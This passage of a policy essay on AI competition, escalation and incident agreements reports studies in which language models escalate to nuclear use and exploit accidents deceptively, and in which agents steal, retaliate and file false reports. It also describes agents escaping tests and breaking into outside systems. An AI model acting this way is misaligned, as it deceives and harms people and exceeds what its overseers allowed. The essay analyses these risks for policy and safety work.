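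Anthropic thus went from restricting who could use the model to restricting what the public could use it for. This fits its original aim of giving defenders a head start, since they got nine weeks before the public release and the public version was meant to give attackers no help at all. This evidence suggests that Anthropic changed the limit as safeguards and defences improved.

The new limit is harder to keep, though, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model but not whether its filters work. By Schelling's reasoning, competitors can recognise a line such as "no public release", but they can argue about which filters are good enough to allow one. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to relax its limit. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at about the same time as OpenAI, and a wider release could attract customers. These reasons don't establish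 that a competitor's decision made it do so.

The closest thing to such evidence came after Anthropic released Fable 5. American officials thought they had found a way around the model's filters that would let users search for software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that the same ability was "already available in other publicly-available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5", according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The competitor clauses rely on the same reasoning, but Anthropic used it here to defend a release it had already made, so it may not have been the reason for the release.

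After Fable 5, OpenAI restricted its own next model, GPT-5.6, rather than opening it to everyone. DW reports that the government asked it to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI also had a programme for trusted security teams. Two close competitors therefore both restricted their strongest hacking models in the summer of 2026, though partly because the government wanted them to.

### What happened once anyone could download such a model

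After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, American companies could no longer decide who had this level of AI ability. The release doesn't seem to have been a reaction to anything those companies did, because Z.ai had been publishing its models' weights for years. A limit that needs every leading developer's restraint can fail because one of them never accepted it. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had no published safety framework.

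Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who supports open models, asks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* how much the restrictions had mattered. More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, he saw little public evidence of new harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought attacks would have increased, accelerating an existing trend without causing a disaster.

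In late October, after researchers disclosed serious flaws in widely used software such as PHP, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted being nervous about it. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

The calm after GLM-5.3 is also a poor guide to what would have happened in April. By the time Z.ai published its model, defenders had been using Mythos for months and had found thousands of flaws before attackers could. If the restriction worked, the later release should have done less damage than one in April would have.

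American companies can now argue that their filters protect very little, since anyone can download a similar model without them. This is the situation OpenAI's clause describes. If OpenAI weakened its protections against hacking and publicly cited GLM-5.3 as the reason, that would be much better evidence that one competitor relaxes its limits in response to another than anything from the first half of the year. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their filters, it would suggest that liability, customers or the government matter more to them than what competitors release.

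### The June restriction on foreign access

The order of 12 June was a sudden tightening by one government. It was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the use of export controls on access to an AI model unprecedented.

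At first the order affected only one company, although by Anthropic's account a competitor's public model could do the same thing. The later request about GPT-5.6 reduced that imbalance. Anthropic had justified dropping its pause commitment by arguing that no company could safely hold back alone. In this case a government made two competitors hold back within weeks of each other, which no company could do by itself, but it had no such power over Z.ai.

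The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A few days earlier, when the department partly relaxed the order, its spokesman had said the department was keeping America the global leader in AI while protecting security.

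That statement suggests that officials were thinking about foreign competitors, and they may have ended the restriction sooner because a long shutdown would have helped those rivals. They may also have been satisfied with whatever Anthropic changed, or have decided that the original problem was as narrow as the company said. It isn't clear from the public statements which reason mattered most, so the episode is weak evidence that rivalry between states makes them loosen their limits.

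### The August memorandum and fears about the other side

The White House memorandum of August 2026 on foreign criminal groups loosened a limit on who may enter computer systems abroad. Private companies have long helped governments with cyber defence, but Baldoni explains that they have normally worked on the systems under attack rather than on the attacker's. For example, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software in Ukrainian networks, warned the government and sent out new protections through its security product. The memorandum lets approved companies watch the criminals themselves.

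Nothing in Baldoni's account suggests that the White House was copying a rival. The stated target is crime, and the practical reason is that companies own much of the best technology, which would be very expensive for governments to replicate. The change also continues a move towards operating in foreign networks that began with persistent engagement in 2018, before AI agents could do such work.

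Other governments could still treat the memorandum as a precedent. A country that finds an American company in its networks won't see Washington's written approval. If it gave its own companies similar permission, it could say that Washington had done so first, and it might define "criminal" more broadly. That would be a clear case of one state relaxing its limits because another had, and it would be easy to date because the memorandum is public.

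American officials have cited rivals' military AI for years, though they were often predicting what rivals would build. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built machines that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". In 2020 the US Air Force's chief of acquisition warned of a "digital arms race with China". Some Chinese scholars have predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions, and American scholars call much the same idea "hyperwar". If planners on both sides believe this, each side has a reason to automate first.

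*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that talk of an arms race exaggerated the facts at the time, and describes the situation as a security dilemma instead. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, some 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Military spending on AI has changed a great deal since, but the article's main warning does not depend on the amount. A government that believes it is in a race may skip tests even if its rival is moving slowly. As with Anthropic's decision in February, it could relax a limit because of what it expects its rival to do, before the rival has done anything.

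### How competition can also spread restraint

Competitors copy each other's precautions too. Anthropic published the first safety framework for advanced AI in 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them, including Anthropic's closest competitors and firms in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Williams and Freund write that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

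Governments were partly responsible for the spread of these frameworks, since many of the companies published theirs after promising to do so in Seoul. Clauses that let companies relax their limits also spread, as part of the same documents. Still, no company had a framework in 2022, and now a company that doesn't publish one has to explain why.

A company can also gain customers, partners and staff by being known for safety, as Williams and colleagues point out. If it prepares early for regulation, it may have more influence over the rules. Anthropic has formalized this kind of competition on safety by promising to match competitors' better safeguards where it can do so at similar cost, even when the competitor gains no lead from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, which reduces the guesswork that makes the competitor clauses dangerous.

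The law may make it risky for a company to relax its limits because a competitor has. A company that introduces a safeguard has acknowledged the danger, so if it later removes the safeguard and someone is hurt, it can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Blaming a competitor may not protect it either. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after exposure in several asbestos mines. Each mine's owner could argue that the others would have caused the disease anyway, but some courts would hold all of them responsible.

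In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, within days of one another. The head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. This apparent spread of restraint between competitors is conditional. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three statements depend on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can check. None of the three companies offered to stop first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

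## Whether AI systems retaliate and escalate more than people do

Britain's War Cabinet had a day to think before it sent bombers to Berlin, and Kennedy had time to hold back a planned air strike after Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba. AI could change such decisions in two ways. Officials might ask a model what had happened and how to respond, and its tendencies could then influence them much as an armed service's beliefs do in Legro's account. Or they might let an AI agent respond before anyone had looked at the evidence.

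Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from games and questionnaires in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the role of governments.

### Comparisons with people

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. But the game had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

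Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year, using a crisis between the United States and China in which players had no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the national security experts who played the same crisis, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive. Payne adds that the models could not properly account for differences between opponents. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser who had to judge whether a particular rival had made a mistake.

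However, Fontana and colleagues, cited in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), found that language models often cooperate more than people do in adversarial settings. The type of task may explain why the results differ. In a crisis game, a model plays a national leader, and Payne suggests that models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats smaller nuclear weapons as usable.

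### Nuclear crises with hidden accidents

Payne's own experiment included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement.

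When a side chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace its choice with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that side learned that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

GPT-5.2 launched all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning, one step lower, in one game and several smaller nuclear strikes, three steps lower, in the other. Both accidents came on the last turn, so the games do not show how the rival would have replied. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

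A side could publicly admit an accident, but all three models sometimes reasoned about how to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2 called one of its own accidents a "madman" window because the rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. At Anzio, by contrast, the Allied commander reportedly told the Germans at once that a gas release was an accident.

The rival also had little chance of recognising an accident, because it saw only that the other side had gone further than announced, which the models often did on purpose. About 70 per cent of the time, Claude's actions in the middle range went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 once attributed this to poor judgement or a loss of control, and went on to lose the game. In the summer of 1940, Hitler similarly mistook a deliberate British bombing campaign for panic or disobedience.

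The game's design made forgiveness harder. Players saw a record of the last five turns, but the program reminded them of dramatic breaches for ten turns or more. An accident that looked like a betrayal could therefore remain in view after ordinary moves had disappeared.

### How much the rules of the game explain

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and rivals became less aggressive after a nuclear threat or strike only a quarter of the time.

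The scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so a side that held back while its rival escalated automatically lost ground. A large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides gain from keeping a limit. Some scenarios added to the pressure to escalate. In one, players were told that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." People playing to win under these rules might have escalated too.

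Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single decisions. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

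Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The scoring, the pressure of a continuing crisis and differences between the models may account for the rest. A model that seems safe when it answers one question could still be dangerous if a government consulted it throughout a crisis.

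GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with deadlines, but in only one of its six games without them. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model cautious, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this caution. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. If they explain much of it, a model may be more likely to favour escalation when a government asks it for advice after an accident, because the government would probably be in a hurry.

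The comparison with real leaders is uncertain too. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this may be partly due to luck, and that harsher crises might have broken the taboo.

### How the wording changes the answer

Adl and Williams had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland, in which the United States presses Denmark to give up the island. Each of the 3,604 games had five rounds and six players: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. They counted military signalling, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave an alliance as escalation.

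In the English-language games, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory when the prompt described the dispute neutrally, 28.6 per cent when it raised the possibility of American coercion, and 10.9 per cent when it stressed binding international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. The coercion and legal prompts were used in separate sets of games, so these figures don't show whether a reminder of the law reduces escalation when the prompt also describes coercion.

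The data are also seriously flawed because some games, including many of those in Danish and Chinese, came from a stand-in program instead of a real model. Adl and Williams therefore based their main conclusions on the English games, but 317 of those 2,572 also appear to be from the stand-in, and the origin of another 70 is uncertain. The stand-in games are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the descriptions, since all eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

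The researchers expected more escalation when the Russia player had instructions to act as a spoiler, but the rate fell from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have united the other players around restraint.

Models can also give different advice when nothing important has changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

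An official could exploit this after an accident, much as armed services in Legro's account choose which facts to stress. By describing a stray intrusion as coercion, the official might get a more aggressive recommendation without saying anything false. The recommendation could then look like independent support for what the official already wanted.

### Agents that retaliate against one another

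*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied retaliation over a longer period by running five simulated towns, each with ten AI agents, for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade and vote on laws. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings, although their instructions described these acts as crimes. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

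| Model | Crimes as a share of actions, single-model town | Crimes as a share of actions, mixed town | Agents alive at the end, single-model town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back in the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent threatened and robbed the same victim, who threatened it in return. Five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Similar chains of retaliation continued until the whole population died out, days later.

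Retaliation may not have caused that collapse. Punches did not kill agents, who could die only by running out of energy or being voted out. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, though there was hardly any violence among them, and the Gemini agents all survived despite committing crimes throughout the 15 days.

The mixed town contained a clearer case of retaliation. Kade, an agent running on Claude, had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent began burning buildings on the fourth day and eventually burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. But Kade may have been ready to retaliate from the start and had no reason to in the all-Claude town.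 Its response was also restrained, with three offences in 4,122 actions, all against the arsonist.

Influence also worked in the other direction. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as among themselves. This is encouraging, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the figures come from one run of each town. The researchers also used cheaper models, and more capable ones might behave differently.

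### The argument from speed

An AI system no more aggressive than a person could still cause a disaster if it retaliated before anyone had checked what happened. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. They also expect some attacks to become very hard to trace. Their argument is general, but the accidents of 2026 show how far investigation can lag behind an agent's actions. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents took roughly four actions a minute, but OpenAI needed another week to discover that the agents were its own.

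Fast retaliation by AI agents leaves people less chance to intervene, but speed alone does not make each reply more damaging than the last. Suppose two rivals tell their defensive agents to strike back at the source of any attack. If each reply takes a minute and people need half an hour to establish that the first intrusion was an accident, the agents will have exchanged 30 replies by then. The thirtieth will do about 17 times as much damage as the original intrusion if each reply does 10 per cent more damage than the act before it, but only about 4 per cent as much if each does 10 per cent less.

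Financial markets have already had crises at this speed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. Regulators found that an automated program had been selling a very large number of futures contracts, which other programs then traded rapidly among themselves. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in that market, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades.

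Rival states have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause both sides, and nobody can cancel a power cut afterwards. These differences make a rapid series of attacks more dangerous than a market crash. But trading programs deal with one another constantly through a shared market, while an AI agent can retaliate only if it has a way into a particular system, which, as Borghard and Lonergan observed, a state may not have ready. Automatic defences can also block an intruder or disconnect a computer without striking back, which gives the other side nothing to retaliate against. A fast defence could even help restraint, because a victim that has stopped the damage has less reason to respond in a hurry.

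The danger therefore depends on how much authority governments give these systems. There is no public evidence that any state has fully delegated a decision to retaliate to AI, though a government might keep this secret. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said "in some form" that humans will control nuclear use, a looser standard than the explicit pledges by the United States, Britain and France. Automated air defence comes closer to delegation, since its operators may have only seconds to overrule the machine.

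Even without formal authority to make decisions, an AI model can influence the options a leader considers while a person still makes the final choice. Testing a model beforehand gives limited protection because developers replace models within months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones Payne tested, and a government that switched to one could not assume it would give the same advice in a crisis.

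## Whether agreed procedures for accidents can preserve a norm

The competing explanations of failed restraint point to different remedies. If restraint fails because rivals misread accidents, they need a quick and trusted way to explain them. If an organisation's habits determine how it responds, its leaders have to change what it rewards. If limits fail because keeping them requires too much sacrifice, negotiators have to write less demanding ones. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union included some of each remedy, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

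### Why the two navies wanted rules

During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea by flying low over each other's ships, bumping hulls on purpose and practising attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on board (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow might easily have concluded that the Americans had shot it down.

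Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in late 1970. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) suggests that fear of escalation was probably the main reason. The Soviet navy was by then meeting American ships all over the world, and a Soviet interpreter said privately that its leaders doubted whether some of their young captains were mature or skilled enough. The two sides' ships were also spying on each other's forces, so both had crews at risk.

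### What the agreement required

Ships had to stay well clear of one another. They could still watch the other navy, but only from far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. The agreement banned simulated attacks, launching objects towards passing ships, shining lights at their bridges and performing aerobatics above them. Captains had to use agreed signals when their ships were in sight of each other.

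Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of actions likely to endanger ships or aircraft, pass information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals, and meet every year to review the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

These rules were easy to obey because neither navy had to stop gathering intelligence. The 1936 rule on submarines, by contrast, required captains to surface beside ships that might be armed.

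### How the annual reviews worked

The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American delegation, telling colleagues to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right.

The American and Soviet navies kept the details private. American officers had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers they planned to discuss, according to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish the pilot. That admission is good evidence that the rules had become a norm.

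The reviews continued after relations soured. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight violations against a single ship, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the review, but a Pentagon lawyer talked them out of it by arguing that the meeting existed to deal with violations (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish outings, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

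The agreement was tested harder in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. The same year, the American navy secretary John Lehman said that Soviet practices had ended after complaints at the reviews, and that the Americans had changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

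### How much credit the agreement deserves

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures come from an article by a retired American admiral, and Pedrozo does not explain how the incidents were counted. Forty incidents a year is also hard to reconcile with the same article's claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour.

Other causes may explain part of the fall in incidents. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, and rose again in 1970. A comparison with a bad year would exaggerate the improvement. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in 1972.

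The individual episodes are stronger evidence than the totals. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the war between Israel and its neighbours, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In 1983, Soviet ships backed off, which better relations cannot explain.

The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers managed it, rather than career diplomats. This supports the view that organisations decide how rivals respond to accidents, but it doesn't show that the agreement changed anyone's beliefs about how to fight. The Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for its prestige, since no other Soviet service had such a relationship with the Americans. That gave the navy its own incentive to protect the agreement, and such an incentive may be easier to create than a new culture.

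The agreement did not stop deliberate pressure. In 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. In 2016, after Russian aircraft repeatedly flew dangerously close to American ships, the two navies used their annual meeting to reaffirm the rules, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports.

### The collision of 2001 and what followed

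The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but the agreement set no detailed rules of conduct. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting about the collision under the 1998 agreement until September. China asked for about $1 million in costs and refused an American offer of about $34,000.

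Harassment continued in March 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing. Pedrozo points out that an agreement between navies would not have covered such civilian ships. In 2014 and 2015 the two defence ministries adopted detailed rules much like the American–Soviet ones, but dangerous encounters went on.

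Redden and Saunders conclude that a lack of rules was never the main problem. China considers American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast hostile and illegal, and it harasses the ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier. One Chinese officer acknowledged the danger to Chinese crews but told American counterparts that "we care about national security more". American military institutions published most of these assessments, and Chinese officials would say that the surveillance itself is the provocation. Either way, safety rules can't settle the dispute over whether the Americans should be there.

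The U.S. Naval Institute article adds two differences from the Soviet case. First, governments now publicise encounters, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying. Second, the arrangements with China are between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly suspended military contacts, usually over Taiwan. In February 2023 China said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The United States did not believe this and shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from the American defence secretary, so the channel failed in the kind of dispute it was meant to handle.

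### Carrying the idea over to AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for drones and other autonomous vehicles, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. States would agree how these machines should behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and set up consultations between armed forces, possibly with a hotline. States might also mark vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keep them out of some areas.

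Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that states have their own reasons to keep. A country could announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every country did the same, none would gain by shooting first. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that the incentives to break a rule can become too strong, as happened with submarines, and that a marking helps only if nobody has much reason to fake it.

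The border dispute between India and China in the Himalayas offers some support for simple limits. The two countries agreed in 1996 and 2005 not to use firearms near the border. When soldiers fought there in 2020, at least 24 died, but both sides generally kept to the ban and fought with clubs and stones. Horowitz and Scharre think this reduced the death toll. An equivalent rule for AI agents might be "no access to port controls" rather than "no harmful access", because a defender who found an agent in those controls would not have to work out its purpose.

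Prompt disclosure would help, but developers can only disclose breaches they have found. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. If a rule had required notice within three days of discovery, the agency could still have waited 57 days, because OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion in its records. Developers would therefore also have to be required to search those records regularly.

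Identification is harder for software than for ships. An agent can work through rented computers in any country, and one that has escaped a test may not carry a label. It would be more practical for developers to keep searchable records of every outside system their agents contact. A victim could then send a developer the times and addresses of an intrusion to check against its records. But a government that wanted to hide an attack could use an agent outside the scheme, so finding no match would prove little.

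### The American and Chinese channel

In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News reports that they agreed to speed up work on communications between their armed forces in a crisis as well.

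Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the original proposal as a system for incidents that threaten national security. That might cover an incident at a port but not one at a small company whose database an AI agent had entered. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither country is known to have used the channel.

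Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes beyond the earlier promise about nuclear weapons but leaves open what counts as major. In the same interview Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. The two governments are thus already blaming each other for AI attacks while they build the channel.

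A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but that doesn't help when the act was deliberate. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct line for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. American intelligence agencies had concluded that the interference was deliberate.

### An agent in a rival's port

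Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and enters the system that schedules cranes at a Chinese container port. Neither government ordered the intrusion.

China most urgently needs to know whether the attack is continuing and whether it has reached other ports. It also needs to know whether the American government is behind it. Washington needs to know that the port has been disrupted, when the disruption began, and which computers and passwords the intruder used, because companies could search their records only with such details.

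| Port time | Without agreed procedures | With agreed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Cranes stop, and engineers suspect a fault | Cranes stop, and engineers suspect a fault |
| 5 a.m. | Engineers find an intruder using American computers. Officials tell Washington nothing, to hide what they can detect | Officials send Washington an agreed form with the time, the damage and the addresses |
| 8 a.m. | News of an American attack spreads. Washington asks its own agencies, which know nothing, and denies it | Washington replies that it ordered no attack and asks developers to search their records and suspend cyber tests |
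| 2 p.m. | Chinese commanders see the intruder still at work and take the denial for a lie | The company finds its agent, stops it and lists the files it changed |
| Midnight | China disrupts an American port, and Washington sees an unprovoked attack | The port reopens, and the governments begin arguing about compensation |

The least realistic entry is the company finding a match by 2 p.m., since OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without a match, China would have only Washington's denial and the suspension of tests. But if the intruder stopped when the tests did, Chinese engineers could see that for themselves. That wouldn't prove the attack was an accident, because a government can also call off an operation it ordered, but it would end the damage and give Beijing less reason to retaliate that day.

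The column without procedures is also too pessimistic for ordinary times, since most cyber operations have drawn no reply in kind. China might repair the port and wait. The procedures would matter most during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, but that is also when Beijing would be most likely to stop taking calls.

### What rivals can see and what they must reveal

American and Soviet captains could usually see which ship had come too close, so they might dispute who was at fault but rarely which navy was involved. In the port, the main question is who attacked, and the American company holds most of the evidence.

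Horowitz and Scharre answer part of this objection. Outsiders can't inspect an autonomous ship's code, but they can see whether the ship keeps its distance. Rules about behaviour therefore carry over fairly well to drones and ships, but poorly to agents in computer networks, where a victim can see what an agent does but not who owns it.

An accurate report would also reveal something about China's defences and the company's agent. The naval agreement largely avoided this problem because a complaint about a close pass revealed little that the other crew had not seen. An AI channel could limit the first message to the time, the effects and the few details needed for a search. Repairing the flaw would require more information, and a government that hoped to use the same flaw elsewhere would have reason to withhold that information.

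A developer could reduce doubt about altered records by regularly publishing a hash of its agents' records, a short code computed from them that would change if anyone edited them. The hash would not reveal the records' contents. If the developer later showed the records to investigators, they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten them after the accident, but not that the developer had recorded everything.

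### Accidents on purpose

A trusted procedure for explaining accidents would also make it easier to pass off an attack as the work of a runaway agent. Redden and Saunders describe China's risky manoeuvres as what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state raises the danger of an accident to make its rival back down. A procedure that made accidents less likely to escalate would make this tactic safer to use.

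Compensation could make such excuses less attractive, especially if the state had to pay whether or not it was at fault. Governments already accept this principle for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state is liable for any damage its satellite does on the ground. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

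In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a side that breaks the limit alone gains 2 points and its victim loses 3, so an offender that had to compensate the victim in full would have done better by keeping the limit. The victim could then accept every excuse that came with full compensation, rather than only some excuses, as in generous tit-for-tat. But the victim has to identify the offender first. If it does so less than two thirds of the time, the expected compensation is less than the 2 points gained, and a side can again gain by faking accidents.

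Payment also works badly when a state gains something that money does not offset, such as knowing how to close a rival's port in wartime. And states may struggle to agree on the sum, as the quarrel over the 2001 collision showed.

### False reports

A rival could also abuse the procedure by reporting accidents that never happened. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this kind of abuse in three simulated settings, where AI agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were well behaved. The other half were either models trained on bad advice or insecure code, or models told to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the accused from the game.

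The agents trained on bad data broke the rules more often. In the marketing and chatbot settings, some also filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so. Well-behaved agents disappeared there nearly as fast as the offenders. In the fishing setting, these agents' reports were mostly accurate, apparently because another agent's overfishing hurt them too. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishing setting.

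Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that kept a reliability score for each agent and penalised each repeated false report more heavily. The best of these wrongly removed half as many well-behaved agents while catching the same share of offenders. Two governments would struggle to copy this, because serious incidents would probably be too rare to give either side a meaningful score, and no neutral authority would decide which reports were false.

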